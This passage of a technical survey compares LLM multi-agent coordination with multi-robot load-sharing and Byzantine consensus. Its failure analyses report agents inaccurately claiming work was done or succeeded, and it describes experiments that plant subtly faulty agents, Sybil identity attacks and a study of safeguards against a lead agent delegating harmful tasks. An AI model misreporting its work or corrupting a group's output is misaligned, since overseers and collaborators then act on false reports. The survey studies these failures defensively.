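*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three categories as about 42%, 37% and 21%, from an analysis of just over 200 records. The invoice worker's assumption that prices were in euros would fall into the second category, because it did not ask. Its report of success after running only its own tests falls into the third.

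The proportions of each failure type depend on the system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same types to a different set of agents. Disobeying the task's instructions was among the most common failures, at 11.8%, while approving a wrong result accounted for 9.1% and withholding information for only 0.8%. Verification failures were strongly associated with failure of the whole task, as the checking-leader model would predict, although task difficulty may also contribute to both.

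The arrangement of the agents also affects how they fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes case studies in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. When the agents worked in a chain, the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. In groups where agents criticised one another as equals, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

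*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better language models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Counting types of failure cannot establish this. To test it, someone would have to run the same groups with better models, and give the tasks to a single agent to find out which failures come from working in a group.

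The groups that Cemri and colleagues studied share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some failures occur in both settings, such as delegating a task and then not using the result. Others are not in Cemri and colleagues' list, such as never discovering a capability that another agent has. An orchestrator that created all its workers knows which tools it gave them, but one that deals with other people's agents has to find out what they can do.

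## How agents are coupled through shared loads and shared files

Many failures in groups of language models begin when one agent lacks information about what another is doing. Robots carrying a table together have less of this problem because each can measure the motion their combined forces produce.

### Force as a signal

Wang and Schwager (2015), in *Multi-Robot Manipulation with no Communication Using Only Local Measurements*, show how followers can use this motion to copy the leader's force. If the table has mass $M$, acceleration $a$, velocity $v$ and friction coefficient $\mu$, Newton's second law gives the total force of all the robots as $Ma + \mu v$. A follower that knows $M$ and $\mu$ can calculate this total, although it can't tell how hard any one robot is pushing. It then changes its own force $F_i$ at the rate

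$$\dot{F}_i = Ma + \mu v - NF_i = \sum_j (F_j - F_i)$$

The right-hand side is the consensus rule with a link between every pair of robots, so the table takes the place of a radio network. The leader chooses its own force, and the followers' forces converge to the same value. If the leader pushes with 10 newtons, a team of four ends up pushing with a total of 40 newtons.

The followers need accurate values of $M$ and $\mu$. Suppose they all use values that are too high by a factor $k$, and that each of them pushes with the same force $F$. The rule becomes

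$$\dot{F} = kF_1 + \big(k(N-1) - N\big)F$$

which settles only if $k$ is below $N/(N-1)$. A team of four can tolerate an overestimate of up to a third, but with 1,001 robots an overestimate of 0.1% is enough to make the forces grow without limit. Underestimates are safer but waste the followers. If 1,001 robots underestimate by 10%, each follower pushes with less than 1% of the leader's force. The simpler $\mu v/N$ rule has the same upper limit, because above it the followers would cancel more than all of the friction.

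A turning table also causes difficulty because a robot near the edge measures a different motion from one near the centre. Wang and Schwager prove that the forces still converge if the robots grip the table in opposite pairs and the average squared distance of the grips from the centre is below $J/M$, where $J$ is the table's moment of inertia and $M$ is its mass. Robots at the four corners of a uniform rectangular table do not meet this condition, because their squared distance from the centre is three times $J/M$. A small spin would then grow unless the leader applied an opposing torque.

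In simulation, 1,001 robots at random positions moved a 290-kilogram grand piano through a maze, although neither the piano nor the grips were symmetrical. In physical tests, according to Stanford's *Multi-Robot Manipulation without Communication*, four robots with force and velocity sensors used a version that doesn't need to measure acceleration, and four others used one in which the followers also help turn the load.

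The load can also carry information back to the leader. In the obstacle study by Kashiri and colleagues, a follower that detects an obstacle resists motion towards it. The resistance grows as the obstacle gets nearer and the approach gets faster. The leader senses only the sum of these reactions, so it moves the load slightly back and forth in several directions. When a change of direction makes one more follower resist, the relation between motion and force changes abruptly. The leader can use that change to calculate the obstacle's bearing and distance and identify which follower reacted.

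This worked well in five designed scenes, where the leader found 15 of 17 combinations of an obstacle and a follower that had detected it. In thirty random scenes it found only 54 of 147. The figure rose to 140 when Kashiri and colleagues raised the leader's gain a millionfold and shortened the test motions to match, but each outward push then lasts 0.2 microseconds, too short for any real robot. Even at the ordinary gain, the first 18 test motions take about 18 seconds, so sending a map through a shared load is slow, although the load transmits a single push almost at once.

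*PAINT* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026) uses force as a signal for four-legged robots that carry a load with an arm over uneven ground. The robot compares how its arm moves with how the motors' torques alone would move it. The difference comes from the partner's pull on the load. This method avoids force sensors, which are expensive and fragile and pick up noise from walking.

A neural network learns to estimate this pull from recent joint positions, speeds and commands. In simulation, random forces of up to 40 newtons act on the load. A teacher policy receives the true force and learns to walk at a speed proportional to it. A student policy, which receives data only from the arm's joints, learns to estimate the force and imitate the teacher. A separate, pretrained controller moves the legs.

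A rigid load adds up the forces of all the agents carrying it, so Cao and colleagues could use the same policy in teams of robots without retraining it, both in simulation and on real robots. But a follower that senses only the sum can't reliably tell whether a sudden pull comes from the leader or from a teammate that has stumbled. In *A force-mediated controller for cooperative object manipulation*, Carey and Werfel (2022) study helpers that have no information about the task, the surroundings or the rest of the team. Carey and Werfel regard some conflict between forces as unavoidable under those conditions and try to minimise it.

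### Two correct changes and a broken program

Language-model workers affect one another through shared files, databases and job queues, but they can't sense one another's changes directly. Suppose the price worker in the web shop adds foreign taxes and renames the function `order_total` to `order_total_with_tax`. It updates every call in its copy of the code, and all the tests pass there. Meanwhile, the invoice worker writes a new invoice that calls `order_total` in its own copy. All the tests pass there too, because the old name still exists. The new invoice is in a new file, so the version-control software combines the two sets of changes without reporting a conflict, even though the combined program calls a function that no longer exists.

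In a language such as Rust, this error appears when someone builds the program. In Python, it may appear only when the program reaches that line, perhaps with the first foreign order. If the price worker had kept the name but changed the result from cents to euros, neither language would normally report an error. Testing the combined program could reveal either mistake, but testing each copy separately would not.

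A similar problem occurs in databases. Suppose the shop has 5 mugs in stock. Two agents read that number, each accepts an order for 3, and each writes back that 2 are left. The shop has now sold 6 mugs. A transaction prevents this by making the read and the write one indivisible step, so the second agent sees a stock of 2 and refuses the order.

A queue gives each job to one worker, but if that worker stops before confirming that the job is done, the queue gives it to another. The second worker might then charge a customer again, unless the payment carries an order number that lets the payment service ignore the repeat.

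### Locks, branches, owners and merge order

A lock lets only one agent at a time edit a file, so other agents that need the file must wait. If every agent needs the same lock for 40% of its working time, a group of any size can do at most the work of 2.5 unhindered agents. Locks slowed Cursor's twenty agents to roughly this level. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of Cursor's account, the agents sometimes forgot to release their locks. Two agents can also block each other permanently if each holds a file that the other needs. A time limit on locks solves this, but a slow agent may then keep writing after its lock has expired.

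Cursor's second scheme rejected edits to files that had changed in the meantime, so longer edits were more likely to fail. If other agents change a file five times an hour at random moments, an edit that takes 6 minutes has a 61% chance of success, and one that takes an hour has less than a 1% chance. That may be one reason why Cursor's agents kept to small, safe changes. According to the summary, another reason was that no agent was responsible for a whole problem.

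Workers can avoid waiting by using branches, which are separate copies of the code. This postpones conflicts until someone merges the branches, and the longer the branches stay separate, the more conflicts are likely.

A team can also give each part of the program an owner, the only agent allowed to edit it. No two agents then edit the same file, but the invoice worker has to wait for the price worker whenever it needs a change to the price code. The price worker can still break the invoice by renaming the function, which it owns. One remedy is to keep the old name working until nobody uses it.

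Finally, a team can merge branches one at a time and test each together with everything merged before it. In the example, the test fails when the second branch is added, so the worker whose branch comes second has to make the repair. If the price change goes in first, the invoice worker only has to correct one call. This method can be slow. If twenty workers finish together and each test takes 10 minutes, the last one waits 200 minutes. Testing several branches at once is faster, but after a failure somebody has to find out which one caused it.

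Cursor's planners reduce the need for these measures by separating tasks before the workers begin, so each worker can concentrate on its own task without coordinating with the others. Willison quotes Cursor's statement that hundreds of agents on one project wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes thousands of agents building a web browser, a job that had overwhelmed a single agent. An early version with separate planning, executing and evaluating roles improved coordination but still had trouble with synchronisation and resources. In the final design, a root planner delegates to subplanners and workers. The line count shows that the agents kept working, but it doesn't measure the code's quality or how much of the improvement came from using planners rather than removing the locks.

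### What happens when agents work in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measures how well pairs of equal agents handle such conflicts. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents must add different features to the same open-source program. They work in separate copies and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. The evaluation then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so every task can be solved.

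Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

Agents used up to a fifth of their steps for messages. The messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the five models tested, but didn't significantly raise the success rate for any. The agents mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, a pair divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values to use, so their features didn't work together. The renamed function would cause the same kind of failure.

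When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference was significant in seven of eight bands of task difficulty, so early planning probably helps, even though agents may plan earlier on easier tasks.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't in the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send evidence their partners can check,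 such as the exact definition of a new function, and test the combined code before declaring it safe.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also had an extra feature to add, success would fall even without coordination problems, because each feature could fail. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate on two implies about 83% on each and 47% on four. The actual 30% is well below that, so coordination probably got harder as the group grew.

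None of these groups had a leader, and no agent could run the combined program before the end. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups with an orchestrator that specifies function names in its briefs and regularly tests the merged code.

### Which stability assumptions fail

The table compares coupling through a load with coupling through files.

| | Shared load | Shared files |
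|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A slightly wrong push moves the load slightly off course | One wrong character can stop the program |
| Speed limits | Mass limits how quickly the load's motion can change | A whole file can change between two readings |
| Simultaneity | Forces act together and add up | Edits take effect one after another, and their order can matter |
| Sensing others' effort | Each robot feels the effect of the total force at once | An agent sees others' work only when it reads, merges or tests |
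| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a collision | Agents can restore earlier versions, but not recall a sent email |
| Copying agents | Another robot costs money and changes how the team responds | Another worker starts in seconds and may repeat the same mistakes |

The theorems on chains of followers use gains that are ratios of sizes, such as metres of error at one lorry for each metre at the lorry ahead. They assume that a small error has a small effect. The error caused by renaming a function has no meaningful size, so an engineer might count faults instead. Suppose each undetected fault would cause $m$ further faults in work that depends on it, and checks catch a fraction $d$ of those. Each undetected fault then leads to $m(1-d)$ new undetected faults on average. With $m = 4$ and $d = 0.8$, that number is 0.8, and one fault leads to an average total of five, including itself. With $d =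 0.7$, it is 1.2 and the faults multiply. Keeping $m(1-d)$ below 1 is only analogous to keeping a gain below 1, and a team would have to measure $m$ and $d$ on its own code.

A controller can use slightly old measurements of a shared load because the load's speed can change only so quickly. A force of 40 newtons can change the speed of a 20-kilogram table by no more than 2 centimetres per second in a hundredth of a second, so a measurement of that age is still nearly right. A file, however, may change completely in that time. The delay limits for followers also apply only if the maximum delay is known, but a worker may take an hour to reply or never reply. Software can measure age in versions rather than seconds and reject work based on a version that is too old, as Cursor's second scheme did. It also needs a deadline for workers that don't reply.

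In a linear model of a shared load, the agents' forces add, so a push of 10 newtons to the left and one of 15 to the right give 5 to the right. Two edits to the same line of a shared file can't be summed this way, and the later one may erase the earlier. Transactions or a fixed merge order make the result definite. An orchestrator can also prefer changes that give the same result in any order, such as adding separate new files.

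Separate workers also get no feedback from each other between merges. The error equation has a weight for each neighbour a follower can measure, and among these workers the weights are all zero until the next merge. Frequent merging and testing restores some feedback, and so does an automatic message to every agent whose code uses a changed function. The orchestrator also has to check that its workers are still working, because a worker that has stopped may look just like one that is thinking. When robots push a shared load and one stops, the others can sense the load slow down.

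Mistakes are clearly easier to undo in software than in robots. A robot controller must keep errors within safe limits at every moment, whereas a program can pass through broken states as long as a working version still exists. But software errors don't shrink gradually. A lorry that drifts out of place keeps correcting its gap, while a wrong price stays wrong until an agent finds it. Restoring a saved version can remove such an error in one step, but it also removes any good changes made since. Restoring doesn't cancel payments or unsend emails, so the orchestrator should delay those actions until the combined program passes its tests.

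An exact log of changes also makes faults easier to find, but the leader of a transport team has no such record in the force it feels. If a program worked 1,000 changes ago and one change since then broke it, an agent can find that change in about ten tests by testing the version halfway between, then repeating this in whichever half contains the fault.

Stability results usually assume a fixed team too. Suppose followers using Wang and Schwager's rule are set for a team of four, and a fifth robot joins with the same setting. Then $\dot{F} = F_1 + 4F - 4F = F_1$, so the followers' forces keep rising as long as the leader pushes. An orchestrator can change its team every few minutes, so it needs a cap on the number of workers and rules that don't depend on an outdated count.

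Extra copies may also add little new information, because workers that run on the same model may share their mistakes. Averaging ten measurements with independent errors cuts the variance to 10% of that of a single measurement, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 55%. A worker that runs on a different model, or a test of the finished program, is more likely than another copy to reveal a shared mistake.

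### Several coding agents in one robot

*ACAP* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of coupling. Its system assigns parts of one robot to different language-model agents, which write and run control programs. One agent may control the left arm and another the right. The agents exchange messages like software workers, but when both arms hold the same towel, moving one arm also changes the conditions for the other.

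A lead agent starts with control of every part of the robot. It can grant a worker exclusive control of an arm and later take that control back. The system accepts commands for each part only from its current owner, and ownership can't change while a command to the robot's controller is in progress. The arm keeps its current target during the handover, so it doesn't drop what it is holding. The new owner checks the arm's actual position before acting.

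A worker can control an arm without having permission to enter a shared space. When two arms put flowers into one vase, each worker can prepare its flower independently but must wait for the other arm to withdraw before approaching the vase.

He and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that controlled the whole robot. For tasks that require joint movement, they also tested fixed delegation, in which the lead gives instructions but can never control an arm itself. All the agents ran on OpenAI's model Astra, but the lead and the single agent used more reasoning effort than the workers. The table shows average times in minutes on real robots, counting each failure as at least 30 minutes.

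| Type of task | Settings | One agent | Fixed delegation | Lead can take control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent work | 6 | 20.49 | not tested | 13.22 |
| Taking turns in a shared space | 11 | 20.27 | not tested | 13.86 |
| Joint movement | 8 | 16.25 | 26.02 | 13.75 |

Flexible control took about 35% less time than a single agent on independent work, but only 15% less on joint movement. Most of the saving came from reasoning in parallel. Across all the settings, overlap between the agents' reasoning saved about 8 minutes per task, while moving several parts of the robot at once saved about 11 seconds. The agents did about 5 minutes more reasoning in total, which offset part of the gain.

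Fixed delegation was much slower than a single agent when the two arms had to move together. In one attempt to lift a fruit basket, one arm's grasp shifted the handle that the other arm was approaching, so the workers had to exchange messages and plan again. In another task, a worker was waiting for a start signal but didn't recognise the one it received. Software agents can retry a rejected edit from a known version, but each failed attempt by the arms could change the object they were handling.

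When the lead takes back control of both arms to fold a towel, one program calculates both movements, so the workers no longer have to agree on each step and can keep analysing the scene. During one carton lift, the lead diagnosed that the carton was slipping. A worker tracked the printing on the carton and found that it had risen about 19 of the commanded 20 millimetres, so the lead dropped the diagnosis.

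In trials of towel folding and carton lifting, the flexible system completed all ten attempts, the single agent completed eight, and fixed delegation completed three. With only five trials per task, the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The flexible system was also slower than a single agent in one of the eight joint-movement settings, lifting a basket. The results are stronger evidence for letting the lead take control than for using several agents for joint movement at all.

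The lead sometimes does better by leaving control with the workers. To open a bottle, it left one worker to hold the bottle and another to twist the cap, and this was the only arrangement that succeeded. Both the single agent and fixed delegation failed after the robot's arms crossed and triggered hardware faults. Exclusive control stops two agents from commanding the same arm, but the arms can still collide. The agents try to avoid collisions when planning, but the system has no separate layer that checks every motion. He and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

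## What happens when the leader is faulty or dishonest

The lead agent in He and colleagues' robot can take back control of an arm from a worker. That helps when the worker is at fault, but not when the lead is. Usevitch and Panagou (2019) note in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus with Time-Varying Leaders in Discrete-Time Systems* that earlier work on tracking a leader typically assumes that every leader and follower behaves normally.

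This assumption matters because the error equation measures each follower's distance from the leader, not from the goal. If a faulty sensor takes the lead robot 30 metres off course, the followers also end up 30 metres off course, even though their errors are zero. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) points out that in an ordinary consensus group, an agent that isn't the official leader can also bring all the others to any value by holding its own value constant.

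How much harm a faulty agent can do depends on the kind of fault. A crashed agent sends nothing. A malicious agent, as LeBlanc and colleagues define it, can change its value arbitrarily but sends the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine agent can also send different values to different neighbours. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents the problem as a story about generals, some of whom may be traitors. A lead lorry can't easily be Byzantine towards vehicles that watch it, because their sensors all measure the same lorry, but an orchestrator can be, because it writes a separate brief for each worker.

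### Replacing a leader that has stopped

Raft, a widely used method for keeping several servers consistent, deals with crashes by electing a new leader. The leader regularly sends a short message to show that it is still running. A follower that receives no message for a randomly chosen time becomes a candidate, and it becomes leader if a majority of the whole group votes for it. A group of five can therefore lose two members and still elect a leader. Each member votes only once per election, and any two majorities share at least one member, so an election can't produce two leaders. Elections are numbered, and followers ignore orders that carry an old number, so a leader that was only slow can't resume control after the group has replaced it.

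A standby orchestrator could take over in much the same way if the plan and the list of assignments are stored outside the first orchestrator's context. Deciding how long to wait before replacing the first one is harder. Lamport and colleagues explain that an agent can detect a missing message by timeout only if message delays have a known limit and the agents' clocks agree to within a known margin. A language model may work for an hour before it sends anything. A short timeout would replace orchestrators that are still working, while a long one would leave workers idle after a crash.

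Raft also assumes that members may stop but never lie, so a leader that promptly sends wrong orders keeps its position. Some groups vote on each of the leader's proposals and replace the leader if they reject one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in this method. Each faulty leader wastes a round, so a group of seven with two faulty members may lose two rounds before an honest member makes a proposal. The majority may also accept a mediocre answer from the leader when another agent has a better one.

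DecentLLMs, the system proposed in that paper, has no leader. Several agents answer the question, and others score every answer. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 7, 8 and 8 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the median is 7, while the mean would be 4.6. The method works as long as a majority of the evaluators are honest.

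### Agreeing on an order from a leader that may lie

In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With three agents, no method can meet both conditions if one agent may be faulty. Suppose an orchestrator tells two workers which unit to use for prices. It tells worker 1 to use cents, and worker 2 then reports that its own order was to use euros. If worker 2 is lying, the orchestrator is honest and worker 1 must use cents. But the orchestrator may have lied and sent the two workers different orders. Worker 1 has received exactly the same messages in both cases, so it has to use cents in both. By the same reasoning,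 worker 2 must always use the unit that the orchestrator gave it. When the orchestrator lies, the two honest workers therefore use different units, which breaks the first condition. (Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, and refer to a paper of 1980 for a rigorous proof.)

The impossibility result for three agents extends to larger groups. If some method let $3m$ agents tolerate $m$ faulty ones, three agents could each imitate $m$ of them. One faulty agent would then account for at most $m$ faults, so the method would also work for three agents, which is impossible. Tolerating $m$ faults therefore takes at least $3m+1$ agents, or four for one fault and seven for two. Lamport and colleagues prove that the same bound applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

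An orchestrator and three workers can tolerate one faulty agent among the four. Each worker tells the other two what the orchestrator told it, then follows the majority of the three orders. If the orchestrator tells every worker to use cents and worker 3 falsely reports euros, workers 1 and 2 each count two orders for cents and one for euros, so both use cents. If the orchestrator tells workers 1 and 2 to use cents and worker 3 to use euros, all three workers count the same three orders and again use cents.

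To tolerate more faults, agents must also relay what others have told them, which takes many more messages. With seven agents and two faults, the last of three rounds alone takes $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ messages. Every method needs at least one more round than the number of faults it tolerates.

The workers also need a way to compare their orders. Lamport and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee agreement between two lieutenants who can communicate only through traitors. Workers in a star communicate only through the orchestrator, so they are in that position if the orchestrator is faulty. It can give each of them a different order, and they may not find out until someone merges their work.

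### What signatures change

The impossibility result for three agents depends on worker 2 being able to lie about what the orchestrator told it. If the orchestrator signs its orders with a signature nobody else can forge, worker 2 cannot invent one. A dishonest orchestrator can still sign "cents" for one worker and "euros" for the other. But when the workers exchange these orders, each has two contradictory orders with the same signature and knows that the orchestrator is faulty. Both then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as stopping work.

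If agents sign their messages, Lamport and colleagues' method tolerates any number of faulty agents, provided that the honest agents can reach one another through other honest agents. Each order also needs its own number, because otherwise a faulty agent could resend last week's order to use euros and its signature would still be valid.

Neither method ensures that a disloyal commander's order is a good one. If the orchestrator tells every worker to delete the shop's customer records, the workers meet both conditions by deleting them. Lamport and colleagues state that when an input device is faulty, their solution ensures only that all processors use the same value, which may be meaningless. They recommend using several separate devices for an important input, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Similarly, in their original story, each general observes the enemy and the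 group votes on what they have all seen, so a few traitors can change the decision only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided. A worker could get similar protection from seeing the customer's original request as well as the orchestrator's version.

### Ignoring extreme values

Robots need a quicker method to agree on a speed or heading, because they do so many times a second. LeBlanc and colleagues analyse one in which each agent uses only the latest values from its direct neighbours, and at most $F$ of those neighbours are faulty. In every round, the agent discards the $F$ highest values above its own and the $F$ lowest values below its own. If there are fewer than $F$ values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value.

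Suppose a follower at 10 hears 9, 10, 11 and 50 and has to tolerate one faulty neighbour. It drops 9 and 50, averages its own 10 with the remaining 10 and 11, and moves to about 10.33. Without the filter, it would move to 18.

The follower doesn't know which neighbour is faulty, so it also discards the 9, which probably came from an honest one. A faulty neighbour could get past the filter by reporting 10.9 instead of 50, but it would then do little harm. Every value the follower keeps lies within the range of the honest agents' values, so the honest agents never leave the range they started in.

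Filtering can also prevent agreement among honest agents. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight honest agents in two groups of four, where each agent receives values from the rest of its own group and from two agents in the other. If each agent is set to tolerate two faults and the groups start at different values, every agent discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree.

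### Why filtering needs several leaders

A leader often has to take followers outside the range of their starting values, and a filter that discards extreme values can prevent this. Suppose a follower and its neighbours are at 10 and a single honest leader moves to 20. A follower that tolerates one fault discards the 20 and stays at 10. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, prove that when followers use this filter to tolerate $F$ faults, at least $F+1$ agents must behave as leaders for the followers to be able to reach any chosen value. With two leaders at 20, the follower discards one leader's value and moves towards the other's.

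If one of those two leaders is faulty and stays at 10, the follower is stuck again. Usevitch and Panagou therefore give a stronger condition that guarantees success. In any set of followers, at least one must have $2F+1$ neighbours outside the set. For one fault ($F=1$), this requires at least three leaders and at least three incoming links for every follower. A line of lorries that each measure only the vehicle ahead doesn't meet this condition. The condition is slightly weaker when there are leaders secure enough to trust completely.

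Their 2019 method handles a leader value that keeps changing. A follower adopts a value once $F+1$ neighbours have reported it, then passes it on. If two leaders report 20 and a third reports 35, a follower that tolerates one fault ($F=1$) adopts 20, because at least one of the two leaders reporting 20 must be honest. The same condition on links guarantees exact tracking if the agents can exchange enough messages between movements. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) adds relays over several links, which lets a network tolerate more faulty agents than it could by only filtering values from direct neighbours.

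Counting matching reports is harder when the agents are language models. Three honest orchestrators might divide the same task in three different but valid ways, so a worker would have no matching briefs to count. Voting suits decisions with few possible answers, such as which unit to use or whether to send a payment.

### Evidence that two agents are really two

All these bounds depend on the number of agents, so one attacker can defeat them by pretending to be several agents. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes this as a Sybil attack, in which a robot forges identities to gain disproportionate influence. A follower that waits for two matching reports would accept a false value from one robot using two names.

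Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023), in *How Physicality Enables Trust*, argue that physical signals can expose attacks in which one robot poses as several. A robot can measure a radio signal's profile, which is the signal's strength from each direction. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, explain that transmissions from the same robot have very similar profiles. If messages from "robot 5" and "robot 6" have nearly the same profile, one machine probably sent both.

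Noise makes any single measurement unreliable, but repeated measurements help. If each one is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time. Yemini and colleagues prove that with sufficiently informative measurements, honest agents can agree even when the number of malicious agents exceeds half the network's connectivity (the number of separate paths between agents). Without such measurements, the number of malicious agents must be less than half the connectivity. The longer agents observe before they start to share values, the less influence malicious agents have, and this influence falls exponentially.

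Measuring the direction of a radio signal usually takes a bulky set of antennas. The 2019 Sybil paper instead describes equipping a robot with small tags that reflect radio signals in turn, which gives each transmitter a pattern that is hard to forge.

A radio profile can show that two robots are distinct, but not that either is honest. Gil and colleagues write that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". For example, a genuine lead lorry with a broken speed sensor would pass this radio check. They argue that trust should also depend on how a machine behaves, which other machines can often observe with cameras or radar.

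Software agents have no such physical evidence, since one computer can run a thousand workers. Yemini and colleagues consider the classical limits difficult to get round in purely digital systems. Developers have to rely on other evidence:

- A cryptographic key shows who signed a message, but an operator can create as many keys as it likes unless someone outside the group issues them.
- A shared log lets workers see whether the orchestrator gave others different orders, provided that the orchestrator can't alter it.
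- An independent test can show that the web shop charges the wrong amount, whoever gave the order.

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) suggests counting types of agent instead of identities. Copies of one robot's identity share its digital signature, so they all count as one type. If the network has enough variety, this gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on noisy measurements. For language-model workers, the underlying model might serve as the type.

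### Copies that fail together

The $3m+1$ bound still holds for copies of one model, but the assumption that at most $m$ are faulty is harder to defend. The table shows how often a group has more faults than it can tolerate when each agent is faulty on 5% of tasks.

| Agents | Faults tolerated | Faults independent | All agents fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
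| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

Real models fall between the last two columns. Bradley (2024) found in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that wrong answers are systematically correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models that are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

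A developer who picks the most accurate models may therefore get models that share more mistakes than expected, even if they come from different companies. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show how often workers would make the same mistake in a long programming task. Deliberate attacks create a similar risk, because one misleading file could affect every worker that reads it.

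### Tests with a faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a group's performance falls when one of its agents is faulty. The researchers either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. They tested two systems for each arrangement, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text.

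| Arrangement | Faulty agent | Agent giving the final result | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | programmer | tester | 23.7% |
| Equals | assistant or programmer | user agent or assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | debater or solver | judge or critic | 5.5% |

The hierarchy did best, but the faulty agent was never the judge or critic at the top. The experiment therefore shows that a sound leader can limit the harm from a bad worker, but it doesn't test how a hierarchy performs under a bad leader. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer, whereas an orchestrator that gives each worker a different part of the task sees only one version of each part. The experiment also tested only two systems per arrangement, which is too few to separate the effect of the hierarchy from other differences in design.

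Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. When rewritten instructions made the agent faulty, performance fell 11.4% with GPT-3.5 but 18.2% with the more capable GPT-4o, which more reliably followed the instruction to make subtle errors. Huang and colleagues also let agents challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to correct messages. Together, the two changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, so the effects may differ in size with current models.

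*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports hundreds of simulations in which language-model agents had to agree on a number. Every agent could message every other, and none had a preference about the result. Agreement was unreliable even without faulty agents. It was less reliable in larger groups, and a few Byzantine agents reduced it further. Most failures were stalls and timeouts rather than honest agents accepting a subtly corrupted value.

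*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agreement can fail even when the group is well above the $3m+1$ minimum. The theorem assumes that honest agents carry out the algorithm exactly, so this result doesn't contradict it. A language model that fails to use a message it received, or changes its answer at the wrong moment, doesn't meet that assumption even if nobody has tampered with it. A developer could prevent mistakes in the procedure by using the models only to supply votes and values and having an ordinary program count and filter them, but the values could still be wrong.

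### Workers under a wrong leader

Few experiments test what workers do when the leader is wrong. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* rewards sub-managers for obeying even mistaken orders, so training gives them no incentive to object. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can misdirect every worker that obeys it.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) examines safety risks when a lead agent passes instructions to a subordinate. One safeguard is a prompt instructing the subordinate to decline clearly harmful requests, add warnings to legitimate security tests and carry out only the safer parts of ambiguous requests. Another safeguard warns the lead that the system will trace the subordinate's actions to the lead and lower its performance score if those actions trigger an alert.

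The worker's prompt can help only if the worker can recognise the harm. An order to use euros looks harmless even if the rest of the shop uses cents, and a worker that sees only one part of a task may not know what the whole task is for. The invoice worker would be more likely to notice the mistake if it could read the price code and the owner's request. It could then report the conflict before changing anything, but whether it may refuse the order depends on whose instructions take priority.

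## How authority and responsibility pass down the chain

An orchestrator that gives a worker a subtask also has to decide what the worker may do to complete it, and somebody has to answer for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore treats delegation as transferring authority, which is the permission to act, and responsibility for the outcome, as well as dividing up the task. Authority and responsibility can be passed on separately. The owner of the web shop might ask an orchestrator to fix the invoices without letting it edit the price code that the invoices depend on. The orchestrator might let a worker edit the invoices, but it would still have to answer to the owner if the worker broke them.

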